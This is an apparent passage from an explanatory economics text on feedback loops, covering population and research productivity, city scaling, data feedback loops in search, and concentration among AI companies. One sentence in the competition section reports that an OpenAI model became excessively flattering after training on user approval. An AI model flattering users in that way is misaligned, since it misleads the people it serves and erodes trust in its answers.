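Kremer's fuller model explains why population growth eventually had to depart from the curve. People can only have so many children, so population growth has an upper limit even when food is plentiful. As technological progress sped up, population could no longer keep pace, and income per person began to rise. Extra income had led to more surviving children when incomes were low, but at high incomes it led to fewer births, partly because of better education and the higher wages that parents, especially mothers, gave up to look after children. Demographers call the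 change from high to low birth and death rates the demographic transition.

Kremer's figures show the loop weakening after 1960. Between 1750 and 1960, population rose from 720 million to about 3 billion, and the number of people added per year rose from 3.2 million to 61 million. That implies a feedback strength of about 2, the value in the simplest version of his model. Between 1960 and 1980 it was about 0.7, so growth was saturating long before population reaches its projected peak, which the United Nations' 2024 projections put at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

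*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* suggests that when such a model predicts an infinite value, some factor the model omits must take over before that point. For population, that factor was how parents respond to higher incomes, and the population curve before 1960 contained little evidence of it.

Once population stops responding to technology, the feedback strength of knowledge falls back to φ, and steady growth depends on finding more researchers. For decades, countries found them by sending more people to university and putting a larger share of people into research. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, argues that such increases have kept American growth above its long-run rate for more than 50 years. The share of people doing research cannot exceed 100 per cent, so these increases must eventually end, and growth may then slow markedly. Jones also thinks growth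 could speed up, because many talented people have never had the chance to do research.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

How much growth slows depends on φ. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb (2020) measured research productivity, which they define as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. The density of transistors on computer chips has grown by about 35 per cent a year since the early 1970s, the steady rate known as Moore's law. Maintaining that rate in 2014 took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen by 6.8 per cent a year.

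Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the American economy had fallen by a factor of 41 since the 1930s, or by half about every 13 years. This fall could simply reflect researchers spreading out over more products, with as many working on each as before. So they also examined individual products, including several crops and treatments for particular diseases, and found falls there too.

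Falling research productivity doesn't necessarily mean a low φ. If λ is 1, then 1 − φ is the percentage fall in research productivity for each 1 per cent of progress. For chips that is 6.8/35, or about 0.2, so φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues estimate 3.1, so φ is about −2.1. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but chips also improved so much faster that each percentage point of progress made the next only slightly harder. The value of φ also depends on the units used to measure progress. If chips were measured by the number of transistors along an edge, which is the square root of density, φ would be 0.6 for the same history.

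With φ at −2.1, the figure for the whole economy, growth would fade quickly without more researchers. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain, grew by 1.41 per cent a year. If the number of researchers had stayed constant after 2014, that growth rate would have halved in about 23 years.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, re-examined the economy-wide data and found that they do little to separate λ from φ. Research inputs and productivity rose together so closely (a correlation of 0.974) that the 67 yearly figures separate the two parameters about as well as three independent ones would. The ratio λ/(1 − φ) is easier to estimate, at roughly 0.25 to 0.32, provided that research has some effect. But the data do not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that the researchers counted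 in them had no effect on productivity.

It is more likely that the data count the wrong researchers, or leave out other causes of productivity growth, than that research is useless. Bloom and colleagues dropped the falling price of light as a case because it depended on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they couldn't work out whose research to include. Erdil and colleagues also cite an argument that a growing field may have to hire less able researchers, which would lower measured productivity even if ideas were no harder to find. Research effort has fairly clearly risen a great deal without faster growth, but the estimate of −2.1 is far less certain.

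A φ of −2.1 also fits poorly with Kremer's account of the past. With λ at 1 and land's share at one third, the feedback strength of knowledge in his model is 0.9, so the growth rate of population would not have increased with population. It would have increased if land's share were only 0.1, a value Kremer considers for an economy in which capital grows along with output.

Kremer's own estimates are much more optimistic, with φ at 0.4 and λ at 1.2. He derived them from the long-run historical record and modern growth rates of 2 per cent for technology and 1 per cent for population. But American research inputs grew by about 5 per cent a year, much faster than population, so each percentage point of growth in research produced less technological progress than he assumed.

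A λ of 1.2 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate each other's work. The economist Simon Kuznets thought this was likely, because a larger population allows more specialisation and more contact between thinkers. He cited the concentration of innovation in cities.

### Do people achieve more in larger cities?

Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues (2007), in *Growth, Innovation, Scaling, and the Pace of Life in Cities*, compared cities of different sizes using the formula

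Y = cN^b

N is a city's population, Y is a total such as wages or patents, and c is a constant. If b is 1, the total is proportional to population. The table gives some of their exponents and what each implies for a city twice as large.

| Quantity | Exponent b | Difference per person in a city twice as large |
|---|---|---|
| New patents | 1.27 | 21% more |
| New AIDS cases | 1.23 | 17% more |
| Serious crimes | 1.16 | 12% more |
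| Total wages | 1.12 | 9% more |
| Household water use | 1.01 | about the same |
| Road surface | 0.83 | 11% less |
| Petrol stations | 0.77 | 15% less |

The proposed explanation is that people in larger cities have more contact with one another. Contact spreads both ideas and diseases, so patents and AIDS cases can rise together. Household needs depend on the number of people, while roads and petrol stations are easier to share where people live close together.

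They also put the exponents into an equation for city growth. When b exceeds 1, the equation predicts that a city will grow without limit in a finite time unless a major innovation resets the process, and that these innovations must come at ever shorter intervals. But this assumes that a comparison between cities describes how one city changes as it grows. Depersin and Barthelemy (2018), in *From Global Scaling to the Dynamics of Individual Cities*, tested that assumption with traffic delays in 101 American cities from 1982 to 2014. The curve through all the cities did not describe how delays changed as a particular city grew, because its delays depended on its history as well as its population.

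Researchers also disagree about where a city ends. Suppose a million people live inside a city's boundary and 200,000 workers commute from outside it. Dividing the city's output by its number of residents credits them with the commuters' output too. If larger cities attract proportionally more commuters, the exponent will be too high. Arcaute and colleagues (2015), in *Constructing Cities, Deconstructing Scaling Laws*, used population density and commuting to draw the boundaries of cities in England and Wales in thousands of different ways. Most quantities were roughly proportional to population wherever the boundaries were drawn. For the rest, the exponent varied considerably with the choice of boundary.

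The results also depend on statistical choices. City populations differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while income per person might differ by a factor of two, so total income will follow population closely on a graph even if city size has no effect on anyone's income. *Scaling and Hierarchy in Urban Economies* (Shalizi, 2011) looked at American incomes per person instead and found that city size predicted relatively little of the variation. The data also could not distinguish a power law from logarithmic growth in income per person. This isn't surprising, since logarithmic growth would make the total income of a city of N people proportional to N log N, which behaves like a power of about 1.09 in a city of 100,000 and 1.07 in a city of a million, not far from the 1.12 for wages. *Is This Scaling Nonlinear?* (Leitão and colleagues, 2016) compared five statistical models on 15 sets of data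 and found that whether the scaling appeared nonlinear often depended on how the model treated random variation between cities.

Even if people in large cities do earn more, contact may not be the reason, because ambitious and highly educated people often move there and might have earned more anywhere. In *Urban Scaling and the Regional Divide*, Keuschnigg, Mutgan and Hedström (2019) used Swedish population records to separate the effect of social interaction from other effects. They found that interaction could explain only about half of the extra growth of wages with city size. Much of the rest came from differences in who lived where, partly because productive people had moved to larger cities. A country can't raise its total output much by having its cities compete for the same talented people. The evidence still supports a real benefit from contact, but a smaller one than the exponents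 suggest.

### Population size, contact and the loss of skills

Small populations may also lose knowledge that they once had. Archaeologists have found bone tools in Tasmania from a time before its people stopped making them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, proposed that the island's small population was responsible. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person alive. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck or talent, and a larger population has more chances of producing one of those. The average skill changes in each generation by

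−a + b(ln N + 0.58)

where N is the number of learners, a measures how difficult the skill is to copy, and b measures how much the copies vary. If a is 7 and b is 1, the skill improves above about 620 learners and deteriorates below that. The model therefore has a critical mass, although nobody in it benefits directly from the size of the population.

*Population Size Predicts Technological Complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) tested the idea by counting the types of tool that ten island societies used to gather food from the sea. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 types, while Hawaii, with 275,000, had 71. A line fitted to the logarithms of population and tool types for all ten societies gives an elasticity of about 0.27, so doubling the population goes with about 20 per cent more types of tool. Leaving out Hawaii raises the elasticity slightly, so the pattern doesn't depend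 on the largest society alone. Yet the Trobriand Islands, with 8,000 people and frequent contact with other islands, had only 19 types, compared with 43 on Yap, which had 4,800 people.

Data from ten societies can't show whether population affects tools or tools affect population. Better fishing tools feed more people, which is the other half of Kremer's loop, so the same pattern could appear even if population had no effect on invention.

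*Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) criticised both the models and the evidence. Henrich's result requires learners to find and copy the best person in the whole population. If children mostly learn from their parents, they gain little from a brilliant toolmaker on the other side of the island, so adding people there has little effect. Studies of hunter-gatherers have also tended to find that toolkits depend on the environment, especially the risk of running out of food, rather than on population size. In 2013, Collard and colleagues did find an effect of population size among small-scale farming and herding societies. Size may therefore matter under some conditions, but it doesn't seem to explain in general why past societies gained or lost technology.

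Experiments can settle the direction of cause, at least for simple tasks. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial Connectivity Increases Cultural Accumulation Within Groups*, asked people to combine ingredients to develop a remedy in a computer game. Players could follow different lines of discovery, and the best remedies combined results from more than one. In some groups, all players could see one another's results. Other groups were the same size but only partly connected, so discoveries spread more slowly between subgroups.

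In the fully connected groups, players copied whoever was ahead and soon all pursued the same approach. As in Arthur's model of competing technologies, an early lead attracted followers and closed off the alternatives. The partly connected groups kept a wider range of solutions and sometimes combined them into complex remedies that no fully connected group found.

Splitting a group into isolated subgroups can help it explore more lines of discovery. Suppose there are two lines, the best remedy needs both, and each subgroup picks one at random. Two subgroups cover both lines half of the time, and four cover both 87.5 per cent of the time. The subgroups must still meet eventually to combine their results, and if they are too small, each may progress slowly or lose what it has learned. The experiment used a problem that rewards variety. On a problem with only one useful line, full contact would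 probably have been faster, because everyone could start immediately from the best result so far.

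## Data collected from users

In Derex and Boyd's computer game, players learned by seeing one another's results. A company can pool data from its users even if they never meet. Google Maps, for example, uses information from drivers to predict traffic for everyone else. If better predictions attract more drivers, who supply more data, the product has a data feedback loop.

### The links in the loop

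More use generates more data, more data improve the product, and a better product attracts more use. As in the aircraft example, the feedback strength r is the product of the elasticities around the loop:

r = a × b × c

Here a is the percentage increase in the data collected each day when use rises by 1 per cent, b is the percentage increase in quality when the company holds 1 per cent more data, and c is the percentage increase in use when quality rises by 1 per cent. Quality can be measured on any scale, as long as b and c use the same one, because the scale cancels out.

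Suppose the company collects data in proportion to use (a = 1), b is 0.1 and c is 3. Then r is 0.3, so doubling the company's data raises the rate at which it collects more by only 23 per cent. If c is zero, perhaps because employers choose the software and never ask their staff about it, r is also zero, however quickly the software learns. A single weak link can therefore stop the loop from accelerating, unless another link is strong enough to compensate.

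### Why more data add less

The link from data to quality tends to weaken as data accumulate. Suppose a shop wants to estimate the demand for a product. Before it has any data, its error has a variance of 1, and each observation of demand contains independent noise that also has a variance of 1. After n observations, the variance of the error is

1/(1 + n)

The first observation removes 0.5. The ninety observations from the 10th to the 99th together remove 0.09, and all later ones can remove at most 0.01. The shop's forecasts will also contain errors that no amount of past data could prevent, for example when a storm keeps customers at home.

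Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) show in *A Model of the Data Economy* that data used only for forecasting cannot sustain economic growth indefinitely unless perfect forecasts would allow infinite output and people could predict the future perfectly from what they can observe today. They make an exception for data used in research, which could lead to new technologies rather than just better use of existing ones.

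Diminishing returns apply to each question separately, so a company can have plenty of data about one thing and almost none about another. Suppose a large search engine handles 100 times as many searches as a small one. If the small engine has received a query 10,000 times, its data show almost exactly which results people want, and the large engine's million observations add little accuracy. If the small engine has received a query once, the formula gives an error variance of 0.5, compared with 0.01 for the large engine.

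More users also bring new queries. Suppose people type 100 million different queries, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. After a million searches, the queries that would have come up at least once on average account for about 60 per cent of traffic. The share rises to 72 per cent after 10 million searches and 85 per cent after 100 million. Each tenfold increase in data adds about 12 percentage points, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the data until few new queries are left.

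Data also go stale. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, firms forecast something that keeps changing, so a firm that stops collecting data becomes less accurate. Suppose the change adds 0.1 to the variance of each firm's forecast error every month, and that one firm starts with a variance of 0.01 and its rival with 0.1. If neither collects new data, their variances after two months are 0.21 and 0.30. By this measure, the leader goes from being ten times as accurate as its rival to 1.4 times as accurate.

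They turn this into a formula for depreciation. Let Ω be the precision of a firm's forecast, defined as 1 divided by the variance of its error. Without new data, the fraction of precision lost in one period is

1 − 1/(ρ² + σ²Ω)

where ρ measures how strongly the present state carries over to the next period, and σ² is the variance of the new changes. In the example, ρ is 1 and σ² is 0.1, so the leader loses 91 per cent of its precision in the first month and its rival loses 50 per cent. Accounting rules write off data over three years, like software. Farboodi and Veldkamp expect the true rate to vary widely, because data on where customers live stay useful for much longer than data on share trading.

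### How small firms can have increasing returns

A data feedback loop can still produce increasing returns when a firm has little data. In Farboodi and Veldkamp's model, each firm chooses a production technique, and the closer it is to the best technique, the better the firm's product. Every sale provides data about which technique is best. A firm with better data makes a better product, which earns more per unit, so the firm produces more and collects more data.

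The loop can be strong at first because a product may need a minimum quality before anyone will pay for it. In a simplified version of the model, each observation is much noisier than in the shop's case, so the variance of the error after n observations is 1/(1 + n/100). A unit of the product is worth 0.8 minus that variance. The firm chooses its output to maximise current profit. With the production function that Farboodi and Veldkamp calibrate, a 1 per cent rise in the product's worth raises output by two thirds of 1 per cent.

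| Observations | Error variance | Worth of the product | Feedback strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| 9,900 | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

At 30 observations, the product is worth so little that a small improvement raises its value by a large percentage. By 900 observations, the loop has almost stopped, although the product is still improving slightly.

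With fewer than 25 observations, the product has negative value, and the firm can collect data only by producing at a loss. Farboodi and Veldkamp compare this to Amazon, which lost $2.8 billion in its early days. The same reasoning explains why a company might give away an app that was expensive to develop in exchange for its users' data. A firm that can't afford such losses may get stuck with a poor product that generates too little data to improve it. A firm can also buy data from others, which speeds up its growth.

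The result applies to a newcomer among established firms whose good products keep prices low. When all firms instead start with little data, good products are scarce and expensive. The high prices encourage firms to produce a lot immediately, so the economy grows quickly at first and then slows. Farboodi and Veldkamp also find that, for some parameter values, diminishing returns dominate even for a single newcomer.

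### Learning from one user and from many

A product can learn about one person without improving for anyone else. Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, call this within-user learning and give the example of Google's Nest thermostat, which learns the temperatures a household prefers. Google Maps uses across-user learning, in which data from some drivers improve predictions for others.

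Only across-user learning creates a kind of network effect. In Hagiu and Wright's model of it, two firms compete for the same customers in every period, and a firm's product improves each time it wins them, up to a limit. The firm that wins one period has a greater advantage in the next and keeps winning. Within-user learning instead makes each customer more reluctant to switch, because a rival would have to learn their preferences from the beginning.

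All else being equal, the same firm wins whether learning is across users or within-user, but it earns more when learning is across users. When learning is within-user, customers take into account that they would benefit later from a stronger rival, so the winning firm has to offer them a better price.

A firm with more data can still lose to an entrant. Suppose an incumbent's product is worth $15 to each customer and no longer improves with more data. An entrant's product is worth $8 but would gain $1 with each period of sales, up to $18. In Hagiu and Wright's simplest model, competition leads to whichever outcome creates more total value over time. If a dollar next period is worth 95 cents today, the entrant wins by selling below cost until its product has improved. At 90 cents, the future gain doesn't justify the early losses, and the incumbent keeps the market.

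Customers have to guess what others will do when a product improves while people are using it, or when it learns both from each customer's own use and from other customers' use. The outcome can then be inefficient. If a search engine gradually adapts to each user, people have a reason to pick the one they expect others to pick, because they will be reluctant to leave it later. Hagiu and Wright therefore think that Google probably benefits from a real network effect in search, even though switching to Microsoft's Bing is free.

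They find that giving the losing firm more data generally benefits consumers. But if firms expect a law that forces them to share data, they have less reason to attract customers with low prices, which may leave consumers worse off. In an article quoted in Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge*, Hagiu also warns executives that the belief in an unbeatable advantage from customer data is "usually wrong".

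### Measured returns in forecasting and search

Companies' own records show diminishing returns to data. Bajari et al. found that Amazon's forecasts became more accurate as the data covered a longer period, but that the improvements shrank. He et al. compared several hundred billion searches on two large search engines, measuring quality by the share of searches in which people clicked the top result. This share rose with the number of past searches for the same query, but by diminishing amounts. Schaefer and Sapi found that Yahoo's search results also improved with more data, and improved faster when Yahoo could track individual users.

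These studies can't fully separate the effect of data from other differences, since a common query may also be an easy one. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues avoided this problem in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025) through an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, which kept its algorithm fixed and changed only the amount of user data. Extra data substantially improved results for rare queries but made almost no difference for popular ones.

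Klein and colleagues also collected results from Google and Bing for the same queries and asked people to rate them without knowing which engine they came from. For popular queries, Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, Google's results were only slightly worse than for popular ones, while Cliqz's were much worse. One would expect this pattern if both companies had good algorithms but Cliqz had too little data on rare queries.

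In one study, rare queries made up 74 per cent of the traffic, but He et al. say that popular queries account for most searches. Both findings may be right, because they depend on where one draws the line between rare and popular.

Lei, Chen and Sen (2024), in *Trade-offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*, report a larger experiment in China. A search company used a market leader's system to suggest queries as people typed. Over 108 days, it withdrew the leader's suggestions from a randomly chosen share of its more than 2 million users. According to Klein and colleagues, this reduced clicks on suggestions by 4.6 per cent. The effect may not come from data alone, because the leader's system also included its algorithm.

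Better results strengthen the loop only if they attract more users. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) studied whether more data improves Bing's results and whether better results attract users. Using Bing's search logs, they estimated that as people repeated a new query, clicks on its results rose with the logarithm of the number of searches. They predict that access to Google's data would increase the share of Bing searches leading to a click from 23.5 to 24.8 per cent.

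Researchers ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop search users to measure how users respond to the quality of search results. They paid some Google users $10 to switch to Bing for two weeks. For a random subset of these users, a browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results. People noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share in this group was only 3.4 percentage points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment can't rule out a fall of as much as 9 points.

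As a rough calculation, suppose that the companies' data are proportional to their shares of the American desktop market, so that adding Google's data to Bing's would make Bing's stock about nine times as large. The predicted rise in clicks then gives an elasticity of quality with respect to data of about 0.024. For the feedback strength to reach 1, a 1 per cent rise in clicks would have to increase Bing's use by about 40 per cent. That is hard to believe, given that reversing Bing's results had so little effect.

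The response was weak partly because most Google users never see Bing's results. When the researchers asked Google users to choose a search engine, 1.2 per cent switched to Bing. But of those who were paid to switch, a third chose to stay with Bing after two weeks. Improving Bing can't attract people who don't try it, and a company whose product is the default can keep its users for reasons unrelated to data. Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing inattention, switching costs and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11 to 24 per cent, while sharing Google's data would hardly change it.

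They describe their estimate of the value of data as more speculative than their other findings. The estimate is also for Bing, which already has far more data than Cliqz had. On a logarithmic curve, a small engine gains much more from each additional search than a large one. The European Union's Digital Markets Act gives rival search engines a right to request Google's data. Klein and colleagues think mandatory sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not sufficient, which fits the finding that users respond weakly to quality.

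### A threshold between several companies and one

In *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) apply the loop to companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots. "Digital intelligence capital" is their name for a company's stock of general model capability. Better models attract a larger share of users, whose requests supply data to improve the models further. When a company falls behind the leader, its models also lose value faster.

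Their main measure of the loop is "flywheel intensity", the rate at which companies turn use into training data divided by the rate at which those data go stale. They simulated a market with four companies, one of which started with 10 per cent more data. When flywheel intensity was below about 1.5, the early lead faded and the companies ended up with equal shares. Above 1.5, the leader took the whole market.

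Zhang and Zhang chose the simulation's parameters rather than measuring them in a single real market. They set the sensitivity of demand to capability at 2.5, returns to scale in producing capability at 1.3, and the penalty for falling behind at 0.6. They justify these values loosely with industry patterns, such as users abandoning older models. They set the baseline flywheel intensity at 1.2 because this is below the threshold, so the stability of their baseline market isn't evidence that the real one is stable.

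The threshold itself is doubtful. Their algebra says that one company will take over when

(ηQ/μD) × θ(1 − 1/N) × γ(1 − α) > δ₂

Q is a company's use, D is its stock of data, η is the rate at which it turns use into data, and μ is the rate at which data go stale. N is the number of companies, θ is the sensitivity of demand, γ is returns to scale, α is the share of computing power in production (0.35), and δ₂ is the penalty for falling behind. In a steady state, data come in as fast as they go stale, so ηQ equals μD and the first factor is always 1. The left side is then 1.58, above the penalty of 0.6. The formula implies that the baseline market should tip to one company whatever its flywheel intensity, which contradicts the simulation.

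Flywheel intensity does not affect the leader's percentage advantage in data, because it multiplies every company's data by the same factor. If every company becomes twice as good at turning use into data, each has twice as much.

Zhang and Zhang are also inconsistent about how strongly progress elsewhere reduces the worth of a company's models. They derive a value of 2.8 but use 1.5 when they check their simulation. A company that stops improving would lose 23 per cent of its models' worth in a year at 1.5, and 36 per cent at 2.8. Their robustness test varies flywheel intensity by only 20 per cent either way, from 0.96 to 1.44, so it never crosses the supposed threshold.

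Some threshold between a stable market and a single winner is still plausible, because early leads can grow only if the feedback outweighs whatever helps rivals catch up. But the figure of 1.5 is very weak evidence of where the AI industry stands. In web search, the measured responses to data and quality are far weaker than those Zhang and Zhang assume for AI.

### How much do language models learn from users?

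A language model can become useful before it has any users, because developers first train it on large amounts of existing text. They can buy more text or use material that is free to everyone. *Rethinking Competition Regulation in Generative AI*, a Mercatus Center working paper (2025), argues that access to data is therefore not currently a barrier to entering the market. It points out that technology giants with huge amounts of user data still face strong competition from independent companies and start-ups.

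This is good evidence that a company can build a competitive model without a large existing stock of user data. User data could still help later, once a start-up with a successful chatbot has users of its own.

Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data Layered Power*, argues that market power increasingly comes from control over future data rather than from the datasets companies already hold. Staleness supports part of this argument, because a lead based on old data shrinks quickly while a company with many current users keeps receiving new data. But Radsch's case study is Google Search, where people reveal a preference whenever they click a result. Chatbot users often leave without indicating whether the answer was correct, so their conversations may be less informative.

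Some conversations are much more useful to a chatbot's developer than others. If a programmer corrects the chatbot's code, the developer learns both what went wrong and how to fix it, but it learns almost nothing from a thousand people asking for the capital of France. As with search, user data are likely to be most valuable for unusual requests that public text covers poorly.

When a chatbot remembers a user's projects and preferences, that is within-user learning. It may make that person reluctant to switch to another chatbot, but it doesn't improve the model for anyone else. An across-user loop can form only if developers use data from users to improve the shared model.

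Developers can also create training data without users, for example by having a model attempt thousands of programming tasks and running tests to see which solutions work. Synthetic data of this kind weakens the link between a company's popularity and its supply of data, because a company with few users can also create it if it can afford the computing power. Zhang and Zhang count synthetic data as something that strengthens the flywheel, but it would do so only if creating it depended on having many users.

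User data may become more important if public text runs out. Zhang and Zhang cite a 2024 forecast by Villalobos and colleagues that developers will have used up high-quality language data by 2028. Whether companies with many users would then gain an advantage depends on how well synthetic and purchased data can replace what users provide. The Cliqz experiment suggests measuring this by training the same model with different amounts of user data and comparing the results on common and rare requests.

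### The decline of public question sites

Much of the public text that developers rely on comes from people answering one another's questions. Oxera's *Data enabled learning policy implications* (2021) gives Quora and the programming site Stack Overflow as examples of ordinary network effects, because more users share more information. These network effects don't require the company running the site to learn anything from its data.

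Chatbots can now answer many of the questions people post on Stack Overflow. In 2024, Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs reported that activity on the site fell by about 25 per cent, relative to similar sites, within six months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The comparison sites were Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. The fall was larger for the most widely used programming languages, as one would expect if people were asking ChatGPT instead.

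The posts that disappeared were not just simple or repetitive ones. The study found no significant change in users' ratings of posts, and experienced contributors reduced their activity about as much as newer ones.

A network effect can turn this kind of substitution into a much larger decline. In the Rohlfs example, the price is 0.16 and 80 per cent of people belong to the network. Suppose a free alternative worth 0.05 to everyone becomes available. This has the same effect as raising the price to 0.21, so membership falls to 70 per cent. If the alternative is worth 0.10, the effective price is 0.26, just above the highest price at which the network can survive, and membership falls to zero.

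The 25 per cent fall doesn't show how much of the decline on Stack Overflow came from users leaving because others had left. People might have moved their questions to ChatGPT without making the site worse for anyone else. Stronger evidence would be that the remaining users left because they waited longer for answers or received fewer of them.

On a question site, unlike a telephone network, old answers remain available after their authors have left. They can attract readers for years, but answers about software become outdated as the software changes. When people ask a chatbot about a new version instead of posting on the site, their questions and any corrections go to one company rather than being available to other programmers and every AI developer.

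## Competition among AI companies

Programmers now ask a few companies' AI models many of the questions they once posted in public. If popularity made a company's models much better, the market should tip to one company, and rivals should find it very hard to win customers back.

At the end of 2023, the market already seemed to have tipped. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) put OpenAI's share of spending on generative AI at 39 per cent. Microsoft, whose products relied on OpenAI's models, had another 30 per cent, and Google DeepMind had 7 per cent. Anthropic was small enough to appear under "others".

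By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had probably overtaken OpenAI in revenue. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Two weeks later, *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (Business Times, 2026) put OpenAI's above $40 billion. *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios, 2026) put it close to $70 billion by late September. The Reuters and Axios figures come from unnamed sources, and all three extrapolate a short period to a full year, so the exact order is uncertain. But if lock-in were strong, Anthropic could not have gone from comparatively little revenue in 2023 to roughly the same revenue as OpenAI within three years.

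The lead in quality has also passed between companies. Korinek and Vipra use scores from LMSYS, a ranking in which people compare two models' answers to the same request. Anthropic briefly led in March 2024 and Google DeepMind in early August. By November OpenAI led again, 37 points ahead of Google, which means that people would prefer its answer to Google's about 55 per cent of the time. On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on the index published by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

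### Network effects and economies of scale

Korinek and Vipra still thought the market might concentrate. Online platforms also competed fiercely at first, until most entrants could no longer bear their losses and the survivors could raise prices. In 2024, many observers thought AI companies' prices barely covered the cost of running their models. Companies can't recover the cost of training at such prices, so a price war is weak evidence that many of them will survive.

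Training is a fixed cost, like developing Windows, and spreading it over more customers is an ordinary economy of scale. Korinek and Vipra report that spending on computing for the leading models had grown by a factor of 3.09 a year for 15 years. Suppose the companies in a market together have $10 billion a year left after running costs, and each must spend $1 billion a year on training. The market can support ten companies. After three years of growth at that rate, each company must spend about $30 billion a year on training, and a market of the same size can't support even one.

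The number of companies therefore depends on whether the market grows as fast as the cost of training. OpenAI's revenue grew about that fast, rising from an annualised $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026).

In *The AI Regime*, a working paper from the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, Moggi (2026) argues that concentration is inherent in the technology. Better models require more computing power, data and engineering together, so spreading money over many small projects achieves little, and each generation of models builds on the one before. Moggi describes this as increasing returns in the production of knowledge, in addition to any network effect among users. But in the scaling research he cites, each further increase in computing power improves a model by less, so his argument is more convincing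 about the cost of competing than about the rewards of being ahead.

Revenue can also pay for more computing power, which improves the model and brings in more revenue. This is a feedback loop but not a network effect, because customers benefit from the company's spending rather than from each other. Suppose a company adds computing capacity in proportion to its revenue. In a formula many researchers use, 1 per cent more computing power reduces the avoidable part of a model's prediction error by about 0.155 per cent. For the feedback strength to reach 1, a 1 per cent reduction in that error would have to raise revenue by about 6.5 per cent. That is possible while customers flock to whichever model is best, but outside investment makes a company's computing power less dependent on its popularity. xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, had the third-ranked model 17 months later without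 first building a large business.

User data could produce a network effect through the data feedback loop. Korinek and Vipra consider this the main exception to their view that network effects matter much less for AI models than for platforms, though they don't think user data is the main source of improvement. Since late 2024, developers have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that user data is almost irrelevant to this process. They add that training too heavily on users' approval can do harm, as OpenAI found in 2025 when one of its models became excessively flattering.

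Reinforcement learning is a good reason to doubt that AI companies benefit from a network effect, but a weaker reason to doubt that the industry will become concentrated. Someone has to build the problems and simulated workplaces and pay for the millions of attempts. These are also fixed costs, so reinforcement learning replaces some of the network effect with another economy of scale.

Leading AI companies may benefit from a network effect among their researchers. According to Korinek and Vipra, people at the leading laboratories benefit considerably from working with one another and prefer employers with plenty of computing power. A newcomer therefore has to pay a premium to hire them.

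Google and Microsoft have another advantage in distribution, because they can add a model to office software that people already use. Selling several products through one channel saves money, an economy of scope. The experiments with Bing showed that a default can also keep customers who would be just as happy with a competing product.

Developer tools can have an indirect network effect, as operating systems do. Outsiders built more than 100,000 custom versions of ChatGPT within a year of OpenAI allowing them to.

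The same mechanism may be stronger in chips. Programmers write AI software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, partly because so much software already uses it. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia had 98 per cent of the market for graphics processors in data centres. Nvidia's chips may also have been better, so that share doesn't show how much CUDA contributed. The largest customers can depend less on Nvidia. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips and can spread the cost of writing software for them over a huge amount of computing.

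### Why a bigger budget may buy less and less

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that diminishing returns will eventually erase most of the advantage of a large training budget. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training a model with one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies the budget by 3.57 every year. Their measure of quality is loss, a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text:

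L = 1070C^(−0.155) + 1.7

C is effective computing power, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. The 1.7 is loss that no amount of computing can remove, because text is partly unpredictable, and the rest is reducible loss.

Both developers benefit from progress that they don't pay for. Hardware gives 1.4 times as much computing per dollar each year, and training methods become 2.8 times as efficient, so the small developer's C grows by a factor of about 3.9 a year. The large developer's grows by a factor of 14. If $1,000 initially buys 10²⁰ calculations, the formula gives these results:

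| Years | Large developer's budget | Reducible loss, small developer | Reducible loss, large developer | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.8 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.012 | 52 |

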